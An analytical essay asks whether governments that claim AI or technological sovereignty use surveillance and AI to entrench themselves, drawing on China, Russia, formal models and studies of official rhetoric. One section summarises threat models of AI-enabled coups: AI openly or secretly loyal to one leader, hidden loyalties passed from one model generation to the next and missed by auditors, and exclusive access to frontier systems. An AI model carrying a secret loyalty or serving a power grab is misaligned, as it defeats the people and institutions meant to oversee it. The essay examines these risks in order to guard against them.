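# How governments that claim technological sovereignty use AI and surveillance to stay in power

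## What the claim is and what would count as evidence for it

Technological sovereignty is a state's claim to control the digital technology used on its territory. Governments and scholars also call it digital sovereignty or cyber sovereignty, and they have extended the idea from networks and data to artificial intelligence. Governments of almost every kind now make this claim, most often because so much of the technology they rely on comes from the United States or China. Some of them have also used digital tools to watch opponents and control what citizens can read. Critics suspect that the powers governments take in the name of independence from foreigners end up protecting whoever holds office.

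The suspicion is relevant to threat models of AI-enabled power grabs. A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what means and steps, and what would stop them. In a power grab, a person or small group takes or extends power outside the accepted rules, either all at once or gradually. If the critics are right, a country that others welcome as an alternative to the two AI giants may also be a place where a power grab could happen.

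### The terms

Scholars of innovation policy use "technology sovereignty" in a fairly modest sense. Edler (2024), in *Technology Sovereignty of the EU*, found no agreed definition in Europe but a common core: reliable access to a technology that a country deems critical, without depending on outsiders in ways it cannot control. By this definition, a country can be sovereign over a technology it does not make, so long as several dependable partners will supply it. Sovereignty in this sense gives a government no power over its own citizens. But it is easy to shift from this meaning to a claim to control the technology on a territory, which does give the government such power because its citizens live there.

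Sovereign AI means AI models, data and computing that a government controls, or says it controls, built to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A government may control only some layers of the AI stack, which consists of energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes "harder" sovereignty, in which every layer is domestic, from "softer" sovereignty, in which the government keeps some control and leverage over what it buys abroad. No government has achieved the harder kind. Taiwanese companies make about 90 percent of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, holds about 90 percent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need, as Freedom House researchers noted in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*.

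An incumbent is the leader, party or ruling group that holds executive power at the time in question. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that an election, a court, a protest or an elite revolt can remove the incumbent. This definition is narrower than the one in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015), where entrenchment means that political change has become harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. The paper distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for voting and lawmaking, from functional entrenchment, which works by other means, such as strengthening allies or weakening opponents. Its example of functional entrenchment is Wisconsin in 2011. Without changing any election rule, a Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, a mainstay of Democratic campaigns, and exempted the unions that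 had endorsed the Republican governor. A system for tracking opposition organisers would also count as functional entrenchment.

Levinson and Sachs admit that the line between entrenchment and ordinary politics is blurry, because ordinary politicians also try to make their victories last. Entrenchment is easily confused with popularity, but it depends on whether voters can remove a president, popular or not. A well-liked president whom voters could still remove is not entrenched, however safe the seat looks.

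A counterweight state is one presented, by itself or by others, as an alternative to dependence on the United States or China. President Emmanuel Macron of France expressed this sentiment when he said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". The label overlaps with "middle powers", the term that Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but still aim to influence how it develops. Both labels describe a country's position abroad and don't indicate how it is governed. The middle powers that Chatham House surveyed include Canada and Sweden, but also Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

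### From cyber sovereignty to sovereign AI

The Chinese government brought "Internet sovereignty" into its official vocabulary in a white paper of June 2010, according to China Media Project's *Internet Sovereignty* (2015). The key sentence, as published in China Daily's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), is "Within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty." The section around it treats both hacking and dissent as threats to internet security. It reports that police handled 142 computer crime cases in 1998 and 48,000 in 2009, and that outsiders controlled more than a million Chinese internet addresses. It also prohibits producing or spreading content that subverts state power, damages the honour of the state or spreads rumours, along with obscenity and gambling.

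In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea to the United Nations in a draft code of conduct that called internet policy "the sovereign right of states", as DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* recounts. European governments came to prefer the phrase "digital sovereignty", which is less suggestive of censorship, though speakers often use the two terms interchangeably.

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's "sovereign internet" law on 1 May 2019. Its stated aim was to let the Russian part of the internet run on its own in an emergency or under foreign threat. The law required internet providers to install government-supplied equipment for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining, filtering and rerouting traffic as it passes. Richter (2019), in *Sovereign Internet Law adopted*, pointed out that the law leaves "threat to security" undefined, so the government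 decides what counts as one. It also allows the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block content without involving a court and out of public view.

Sovereign AI is newer and has spread quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects. The index contained one project in January 2023 and, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. The 16 governments on the list in 2023 were mostly rich ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf, while the newcomers of 2026 include Uruguay, a settled democracy, and Cambodia, where one party has ruled for decades. Sellers helped sovereign AI spread. Nvidia, the American chip designer, published its own definition of the term in February 2024 and three months later told investors the business was worth billions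 of dollars.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes projects that have an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in computing, models or data. Some entries are only plans. More than three-fifths of all entries disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A city's network of facial-recognition cameras would ordinarily fall outside the definition. The figures therefore measure how popular the ambition for sovereign AI is, and a long list of projects in a country is not by itself evidence that its government is watching anyone.

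### Good reasons for wanting it

Many of these governments have a strong case for seeking technological sovereignty. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad, and a Canadian government paper of November 2025 warned that such foreign legal claims put Canada's data sovereignty at risk. Companies that store data in China must give the Chinese state access to it. Suppliers can also cut off access to their technology. After US restrictions involving Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, Saran (2026) concluded in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that the British government could not rely on its allies.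 According to CNAS, more countries now train models from scratch because they fear being cut off, even though all of those models lag far behind the best.

Language is another reason. Commercial developers have little incentive to serve small languages well, and public money has gone into Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Alia, which works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque as well as larger languages. Governments also want to protect state secrets and personal records. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and for that job it beat a version of Meta's Llama. A government's reluctance to send its citizens' files to a company in California is not in itself a sign of a sinister motive.

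But a government that wants to censor can give the same reasons. Thailand's science agency released a model in 2025 to "understand Thai context and culture", in a country where the law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy. The Freedom House researchers writing in Just Security expect Thai models to absorb those restrictions. Their forecast is plausible, but settling it would require testing the model. An outsider cannot tell from the stated purpose whether the government is building a better translation tool or one that complies more closely with its restrictions.

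### Three links

The critics' suspicion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that governments invoke sovereignty to justify a law, an agency or a purchase. The second is that officials use the resulting power against opponents. The third is that this makes the incumbent harder to remove.

"Digital sovereignty" is a term that nobody can oppose, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* observes, so governments can use it to justify almost any policy. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes the scholars Jiang and Belli, who warn that projects under this banner may often "disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means". The weak version of this claim, that officials used the word when they took the power, looks easy to show. The strong version is that without the word they would have failed to get the power, or got it later.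 Chinese authorities had blocked Facebook and Twitter by about 2009, before the white paper appeared, so the phrase can't have made the blocking possible. Russian legislators put sweeping rules on storing and surrendering users' messages into counterterrorism law in 2016. If terrorism justifies such powers as well as sovereignty does, taking away the sovereignty argument would change rather little.

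Use against opponents is a separate matter, and Russia again shows why. Human Rights Watch (2020) judged that the official reasons for the new internet laws, state security and users' privacy among them, covered for mass censorship and blanket surveillance. It also reported that most of the laws were in early stages or not yet in effect, and that nobody could say how officials would enforce them. In a trial of the filtering equipment in the Urals, five of eight operators had problems, among them a continued failure to block the messaging service Telegram. So in 2020 there was good evidence of a legal power and thin evidence of its use. (By 2026 Russian authorities were shutting off mobile internet across parts of the country.)

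Counting how often a state uses a power also doesn't show how much of that use is repression. Of the more than 85,000 websites that Russian authorities had blocked by June 2020, the tax service accounted for 34,950, for breaking gambling law. The general prosecutor, who handles calls for riots and "extremist activity", accounted for 6,874. The 21,035 that various courts ordered blocked may well include political cases, but the total would still overstate repression because it includes so many gambling sites.

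The last link is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Putin had led Russia for most of two decades before signing the 2019 law, so his staying in office since then is consistent with the law having entrenched him or having had no effect. To tell which is true, a researcher needs a comparison that approximates Russia without the law, such as similar countries, similar regions, or the same place before and after the law.

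The evidence also has to connect a government's sovereignty claims to its surveillance, because police can watch a government's critics without any talk of sovereignty. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom, reports that US federal law enforcement extensively surveilled online activists who were organising in response to immigration agents in Minnesota. Such cases do not show that sovereignty claims lead to surveillance, and a researcher who pooled them with the other cases would overstate the connection.

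### Two traps

Researchers often mistakenly credit AI with what older tools did. Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or sorts people automatically, such as facial recognition. Digital repression is much broader, covering any use of digital tools to monitor, censor, punish or deter opponents, and most of it needs no AI. Wiretaps and internet shutdowns are not AI, and neither, in itself, is deep packet inspection of the kind Russia installed in 2019.

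Iran shows how someone could mistakenly credit AI with keeping a government in power. In March 2025 its vice president for science announced a national AI platform as part of a "war of chips and algorithms". In January 2026 protests spread across the country and the authorities crushed them. Vesteinsson describes security forces killing thousands of people (some estimates run to 30,000), the imprisonment of around 50,000 more, and a near-total internet shutdown lasting 20 days. AI may have helped, perhaps by picking out faces or sorting messages, but showing that it mattered would require evidence that the authorities would have caught fewer people, or needed more police, without it.

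The other mistake is to count only the regimes that survived, which makes the tools look infallible. Bangladesh's prime minister Sheikh Hasina built up extensive censorship and surveillance over more than a decade, but a mass uprising removed her in August 2024. Hungary's incumbent has since lost power too, in an election.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler without surveillance tools has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year. The chance of lasting ten years is then about 35 percent. If surveillance halves the yearly risk to 5 percent, which would be a large effect, the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 60 percent. Finding one ruler with these tools still in office after a decade is therefore only weak evidence that they work, since that outcome is about 1.7 times as likely if they do. A ruler with the tools who lost power is similarly weak evidence against them, since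 about four in ten would fall even if the tools worked. If a researcher collects only survivors, their survival is no evidence either way, because every case in the collection would have survived whether or not the tools worked. The claim can be tested only with a comparison that includes rulers who lost power and rulers who never had the tools.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these links in several ways. Theorists have explained why AI might make a ruler harder to remove, which suggests what to look for but doesn't prove that it has happened. Studies of official language help explain how governments justify new powers. Leaked files and forensic examination of phones can establish what officials installed and whom they targeted. Statistical work, both within China and across many countries, comes closest to measuring effects on unrest and political survival. Experimenters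 have questioned state-backed chatbots and tested how the public responds to appeals to sovereignty. Finally, there are histories of particular countries, in which all three links have to hold for the same government.

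## Theory: why AI could make a ruler harder to remove

Rulers need soldiers to clear protesters, officials to carry out orders, and powerful supporters to keep preferring them to a replacement, and any of these people can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals badly damaged Nixon, and he left office within a year.

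Most theories of how AI could entrench a ruler start from the ruler's dependence on other people's work. If machines do that work, fewer people can refuse to do it.

Selectorate theory links how leaders spend money to how many supporters they need. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few generals and police chiefs in a military dictatorship. A leader with $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters happy could give $1 million each to a coalition of 1,000, which would buy a good deal of loyalty. With a coalition of 10 million, each person would get only $100, and the leader would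 do better to build roads and clinics. In the theory, this is why leaders with large coalitions put more effort into effective public policy. Members of a small coalition have a further reason to stay loyal if many others are eligible for their places, because they know the leader can easily replace them.

If AI could do the work of police officers and clerks, a ruler would presumably need a smaller coalition and have less reason to govern well. This is an inference from a disputed theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, questions whether its two groups mean much in countries where no working rule settles who chooses the leader. Automation may also add people to the coalition, such as engineers whom the ruler has to keep happy because they can switch off the cameras.

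### Machines that do not refuse

The fullest account of this threat is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, researchers associated with the research group Forethought. *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. An AI-enabled coup is a power grab in which AI does work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. The argument rests on three risk factors: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. It concerns what would become possible, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt such a coup.

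AI systems could become openly loyal to a ruler without anyone plotting it. In one of their scenarios, a country is in a tense rivalry, and its generals buy robots to replace soldiers because they fear falling behind. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers, in a hurry, train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order. The choice is also difficult in itself, because leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. Robots could also be easier to deceive than people, since whoever runs them can feed them a false account of events. After a successful coup, strikes would matter less too, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

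An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues mean more by this than a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a few preset behaviours. They have in mind a system that pursues its real master's interests flexibly, as a human spy would. The likeliest route runs through an AI company. A chief executive who has replaced the human researchers with obedient AI tells it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army buys one of them. Outside auditors could miss it if their own tools were weaker than the company's, or if the company kept the training data from them. (A foreign government could plant such a loyalty as well, which is a respectable reason for a country to be wary of imported models.)

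Exclusive access lets a few people use far stronger AI than everyone else to design weapons, hack, plan or persuade. Companies already use their models for months before selling them. OpenAI, for instance, demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when *AI-Enabled Coups* came out the following April. A head start of a few months could matter much more once AI does the research that improves AI. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that the first four months after this research is fully automated would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. An executive could demand unrestricted use of the best model on grounds of productivity, and a president on grounds of national security. The president could then use the model to work out which of the army's systems would obey orders in a coup.

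Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than that of April 2025. Two of them, open and secret loyalty, would also require armies and ministries to hand important work to AI. Progress since then has been uneven. No army has replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines, but software that matches faces, sorts messages and flags posts for censors already lets a small staff watch a large population. This software removes some opportunities for people to refuse orders, but people still have to make the arrests, where refusal matters most.

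Hacking has advanced the most. In 2026 Anthropic at first withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase access to the model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. A few plotters with such a model could disrupt a country's networks during a disputed election, and would need fewer skilled accomplices than before. Davidson and colleagues also describe plotters who hack an army's autonomous weapons, but this won't be possible until armies have such weapons in large numbers. Project Glasswing probably made a hacking-led power grab harder. It was also a case of exclusive access, because one company decided who could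 use the model to defend themselves.

### A thousand officers

A made-up example shows how much difference partial automation could make. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 officers to close down parliament, and the order succeeds only if at least 800 comply. Each officer has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average, 700 would comply, with a standard deviation of about 15, and the chance that at least 800 comply is less than one in a trillion.

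If the ruler automates 500 of the posts with machines that always obey, only 300 of the remaining 500 officers have to comply, and about 350 will. The order then fails less than once in a million times, although no officer has become more loyal. The switch from failure to success is abrupt and happens at around 333 automated posts, a third of the force.

Real officers do not decide independently, though, because they hear the same rumours and watch each other. Suppose instead that each officer has a 0.1 chance of refusing in two crises out of three, and a 0.7 chance in the third, perhaps because the officers' own relatives are in the crowd. The average chance is still 0.3, but the results are very different.

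| Posts automated | Chance of success if officers decide independently | Chance of success if refusals cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1 in a trillion | 67% |
| 250 | 3% | 67% |
| 400 | 97% | 67% |
| 500 | over 99.9999% | 67% |
| 750 | almost certain | almost certain |

When officers tend to refuse together, the ruler already has fairly good odds of surviving a crisis without automation, and automating half the force doesn't improve them. In the bad crises, only 150 of the 500 remaining officers comply, so the ruler has 650 posts working, including the 500 machines, which is too few. The ruler would have to automate more than 700 posts to have a good chance of getting through those crises. The danger of partial automation therefore depends heavily on how refusals cluster, which is very hard to measure before a crisis.

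The example leaves out how the machines would affect the officers. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups tend to succeed by seeming inevitable, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the military from intervening. An officer who knows that half the force cannot refuse may decide that refusing is pointless. If that halved the chance of refusal in the bad crises, from 0.7 to 0.35, an order to the half-automated force would succeed about 99 times in 100 even in those crises.

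The machines might also refuse, probably all together. If all 500 run copies of one model that its developers trained to reject unlawful orders, such an order fails even if the humans in the other 500 posts all comply. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend training military AI to refuse illegal orders, buying it from several suppliers, and making sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Much of the protection that comes from human reluctance would then have to come from procurement rules and training, and a leader who controls both could remove it.

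### Losing control without a coup

A coup happens on a particular date, but Davidson and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which an elected leader uses AI to find weak points in the constitution, produce propaganda and target opponents, and the checks on executive power fail one after another.

Rose Hadshar, one of the three, takes this further in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Automation lowers the value of human labour, so those who own large AI workforces need other people less. In an interview with Qureshi, she doubted that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries for people working at human speed, would carry over to AI. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. The candidate who offers the biggest material handouts wins, and voters accept this because they are getting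 richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies the labour and the revenue, that reason weakens, even if every official means well and each decision to automate looks sensible. Leaders may also lose control, because they come to rely on advice and systems they cannot check.

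These gradual accounts are harder to test than the coup scenarios. In Hadshar's scenario, presidents could lose elections as often as ever, so counting changes of government would not reveal the problem. In Kulveit's scenario, the incumbent may be safe in office but have little power left. Both accounts also depend on AI replacing a large share of human work, so the record of surveillance states to date provides little evidence about them. A narrower theory fits better where an incumbent uses police cameras and censorship to hold on to office.

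### Repression before the protest

Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a mathematical model of such an incumbent in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. Earlier writers had debated whether phones and social media help protesters more than police. Dragu and Lupu argue that each side also reacts to what it expects the other to do.

In the model a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other measures that stop opponents from organising in the first place. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising. S(r) is the probability that the government stops the group before it gets going, and G(p) is the probability that the group brings the government down if it does get going. So:

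chance of downfall = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Better technology, t, makes it easier for the government to repress and for the group to mobilise. The government represses more when it expects more mobilisation, but the group mobilises less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted.

Better technology therefore always leads the government to use more preventive repression, because repression becomes easier and the government expects opponents to use new tools of their own. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising becomes easier but is more likely to fail. Dragu and Lupu give a simple example in which r is the level of repression, p is the opposition's effort, t is the level of technology, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the two sides' costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = t²/(1 + t²), the opposition's is p = t/(1 + t²),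 and the chance of downfall is t/(1 + t²)². That chance is 22 percent when t is 0.25, peaks at 32 percent when t is about 0.58, and then falls to 25 percent when t is 1 and 8 percent when t is 2. In this example, better technology endangers the government up to a point and then protects it. The values of t don't correspond to anything measurable in a real country, so we cannot use the model to tell which side of the peak China or Russia is on.

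Some tools help only one side. Dragu and Lupu give the example of facial recognition, which is useful to the police but of little use to protesters. Each advance in such a tool unambiguously lowers the ruler's chance of downfall, which in the simple case is 1/(1 + t)². A tool that helps only the opposition also leads to more preventive repression, because the government anticipates its use.

Technological sovereignty promises a government control over the technology used on its territory. Without that control, a government has to accept the tools that help protesters along with the tools that help it. If it can choose, it will admit whatever makes repression easier and block whatever only helps people to organise. Dragu and Lupu conclude that governments with this ability are more likely to entrench themselves. In their model, a government has the same incentive to use the control this way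 whether it acquired it for that purpose or to keep out foreign spies.

An important gap in the model is that it treats the government as a single player whose orders are carried out. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge that leaders must pay their agents and risk being let down by them, but they treat this as part of the cost of repression. The model therefore covers popular revolts but leaves out officers who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues focus on those officers and say less about popular revolts. The two arguments reinforce each other, because AI that did the agents' work would lower the cost of repression in the model.

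### What fear hides

Repression also makes it harder for a ruler to know how much support he has. People who are afraid praise the ruler whatever they think, so he cannot tell devotion from fear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem, which political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. In 1988, after 15 years of ruling Chile by repression, General Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on extending his rule, confident that he would win, and lost. East Germany's rulers were similarly unprepared for the protests of 1989. Some autocrats try to avoid such surprises by running secret opinion polls or setting up petition systems, which let them learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

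AI might solve the problem for them. No government could hire enough people to listen to every telephone call in a country, but software can search millions of written messages cheaply. The Chinese government lets people complain online about some policies but censors posts that might lead to collective action, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that it has escaped the dilemma, at least for a time. The historian Yuval Harari made a stronger claim in 2018, arguing that concentrating information in one place had been the great weakness of dictatorships and that AI could make it their decisive advantage.

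*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the reverse, that AI might give a ruler a very detailed but false picture of the country. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and AI trained on false figures will produce false conclusions. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties have some chance of noticing when an algorithm keeps reinforcing its own mistakes, but far fewer people in an autocracy dare to point them out, so the errors grow.

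In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell later described that essay's arguments as plausibility claims and reported a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. After decades of censorship, people avoid saying dangerous things in public, so the model had few examples of what they might say in a crisis, when censors would need it most. Adding more Weibo data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved the model's accuracy significantly.

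Yang's result is good evidence that self-censorship damages this kind of software, though it comes from simulations rather than from observing a government misjudge a crisis. It also matters for sovereign AI. If a government trains its models only on domestic data, and its public has learned to keep quiet, the models will miss what people leave unsaid. Better data comes from the open platforms that such governments most want to shut out.

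How much this protects the ruler's opponents depends on what the ruler uses AI for. To predict an uprising or find out which policies people hate, a ruler needs to know what millions of people privately think, which fear leads them to hide. But the police need only a face and a location to follow a known organiser from one meeting to the next, and fear does not distort those. A ruler can also stay in power with very poor information about public opinion, as the Chinese Communist Party has mostly done since 1949. So Farrell and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt Harari's vision of an all-knowing state, but a much weaker reason to doubt that better tools help ordinary police work.

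### Predictions that data could test

In every version of Dragu and Lupu's model, better technology brings more preventive repression and fewer organised mass movements. Shootings and mass arrests may well become rarer because there are fewer protests to suppress. A researcher who measured repression by its violence would then conclude that a regime was becoming less repressive when it was becoming more so. The right comparison is between what the authorities do before anyone protests (censoring posts, tracking organisers, detaining people in advance) and how often protests occur.

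Facial recognition should reduce unrest wherever police adopt it, while phones and social media could increase it for years before reducing it. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, warn that governments are sometimes slower than activists to learn a new tool, so a study of its first years may cover only the period when protesters have the advantage. Any test must also account for police buying surveillance AI in response to unrest. Otherwise, a simple count could find the most cameras in the most rebellious cities and make the cameras look useless even if they reduce unrest.

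Testing the claim about sovereignty requires comparing countries. If selective control over technology entrenches incumbents, governments that can block particular services should lose power less often than otherwise similar governments that can't. Showing that they repress more would not be enough, because in the model repression and the chance of losing power can rise together.

If AI replaces people who might refuse orders, the change should be visible in staffing and budgets. A city that buys surveillance AI should later need fewer police and informers to keep the same degree of control. If it hires more police to act on what the cameras find, the ruler still depends on as many people as before, and the officers example does not yet apply. Under selectorate theory, a ruler who needs fewer supporters should also spend less on public services and more on private rewards, although a fall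 in oil prices could also lead to cuts in services.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, heavily automated regimes should be surprised more often. Their censorship software should do worst on new subjects in the first days of a crisis, and their leaders should be slow to drop unpopular policies. Data on past protests and elections could help test all of these ideas except secret loyalties. To find out whether a model has a secret loyalty, technical auditors would need access to the model and its training data.

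## Studies of official language: what governments mean by sovereignty

Governments publish their laws, strategies and speeches, so official language is the easiest evidence about technological sovereignty to collect. Researchers can use it to learn how a government justifies a new power, but not whether officials believe the justification, how they use the power or what effect it has.

Some scholars draw large conclusions from official texts. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, for example, Asmolov (2026) argues that Russian ideas about AI are influencing how other countries govern it.

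### Three frames in Putin's speeches

Asmolov, of King's College London, studied what President Putin has said in public about AI since 2017. He looked for an "imaginary", a scholarly term for a shared picture of the future a technology will bring, and found three frames.

One frame presents AI as a means of domination. Putin compares the competition over AI to the nuclear arms race. This comparison makes AI a question of survival, gives the state the leading role in developing it, and makes ethics and rights secondary.

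Putin has presented Western AI as a cultural threat. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he called the dominant Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of the "cancellation" of Russian culture, according to Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023). Two years later he described dependence on foreign systems as a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value sovereignty", as translated in Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

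In the last and mildest-sounding frame, AI makes the state more efficient by speeding up administration and improving public services. Asmolov's *The Rise of AI Sovereignty*, an earlier conference version, points out that the frames together help justify collecting large amounts of data from citizens to train Russian models. Police could use much of the same data to find people.

Two of the frames have since entered Russian law. In July 2026 Putin signed the country's first comprehensive law on large AI models. According to Interfax (2026), its explanatory note lists technological independence, security and more efficient public administration among the law's aims. The law also requires models to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" (quoted in Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*).

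A reader of the speeches alone might have predicted the values clause, but would probably have expected a harsher law. According to the law firm Denuo (2026), legislators dropped a ban on cross-border AI after a presidential council criticised the original draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright. If fear of Western culture had been the main motive for the law, the ban should have been one of the last provisions they dropped.

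### Did the frames spread?

Asmolov's claim about other countries rests on "reflexive control", a concept from Soviet strategic thought that means influencing an adversary's perceptions so that the adversary freely chooses what suits you. For example, an army might light campfires in an empty valley so that the enemy marches the other way. In Asmolov's account, Russian talk of AI as a struggle for survival changes how policymakers elsewhere see AI, leading them to favour national control and security over other approaches to governing it.

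To show that Russia's frames have spread to other governments, a researcher would need evidence that Russian officials intended it, that officials abroad took up the frames, and that they acted differently as a result. Putin's speeches are evidence only of what he says, and he gave several of the best-known ones to an audience in Moscow. Asmolov is fairly cautious in his own summary, *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates* (2026), writing that the narratives "may extend beyond Russia" and naming no government that adopted them. The evidence shows that officials abroad use similar language, but it remains a hypothesis that they took it from Russia.

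Resemblance is weak evidence here because governments can easily arrive at these ideas separately. Almost any national AI strategy will promise more efficient public services. The idea of a cultural threat is more distinctive, but South Korea developed a version of it separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 described Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed territory. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, that answer prompted Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national position. Macron, who warned of "vassalage", has also called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative. Without a similar study of speeches by democratic leaders, it is hard to tell which of the three frames, if any, only authoritarian governments use.

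The spread of sovereignty language also has rival explanations. China published its white paper seven years before the earliest of the statements that Asmolov used. In *Digital sovereignty* (Internet Policy Review, 2020), Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel describe Russia as having adapted Chinese ideas. They also stress Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, after which many governments demanded national control over communications and data. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* adds that the European Union's data protection regulation and China's Cybersecurity Law set off new debates elsewhere.

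In the clearest case of borrowed wording, the conference version of Asmolov's paper defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capability to develop AI using its own "infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks". This is almost word for word the definition that DFRLab quotes from the California company Nvidia.

Russia's 2026 AI law may allow a better test of diffusion. It creates two categories of model, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops, controls throughout its life and hosts in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may include foreign open-source components. Another government is unlikely to invent these two categories independently, and Moscow now hopes to sell its approach abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's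 *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026). If a customer enacted both categories along with a values clause, that would be much better evidence of diffusion than a similar speech.

### Control over whom?

Pohle and Thiel sort claims to digital sovereignty by whose independence they are meant to protect. Some concern the state, as in Deutsche Telekom's failed proposal to keep European internet traffic on European routes. Others concern the economy, as in Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to link smaller European cloud providers. A third group, prominent in Germany, concerns individuals, who are supposed to gain privacy, encryption and a better understanding of their own data. The term can therefore refer to police powers as well as to citizens' protection against them.

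*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* divides sovereignty differently, using four categories from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, two of which are especially useful here. Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outsiders from exercising authority in a country, while domestic sovereignty means effective control by the authorities within it. A government can have either without the other. When officials argue for Westphalian sovereignty and then write a law that delivers domestic sovereignty, the law does something other than what they argued for, even if everything they said was true.

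Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that definitions of sovereignty based on control leave out the main question, which is whether the control is legitimate. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (Roberts, 2024) begins with the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. Apple and Google offered health authorities a system that worked across both companies' phones, but their terms ruled out a central database of infections. Britain and Germany eventually accepted, while France refused and built its own app. If sovereignty is just control, we can say only that the companies prevailed in Britain and Germany and lost in France, not whose control was legitimate.

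Roberts holds that legitimacy requires the consent of the people affected. It can come from input, such as elections, transparency and accountability, or from output, meaning that the arrangement serves public needs. He finds that the big technology companies have little input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, so he calls them "quasi-sovereigns". But his own example makes it harder to simply favour governments, because the American companies' terms prevented European states from building a central record of their citizens' infections.

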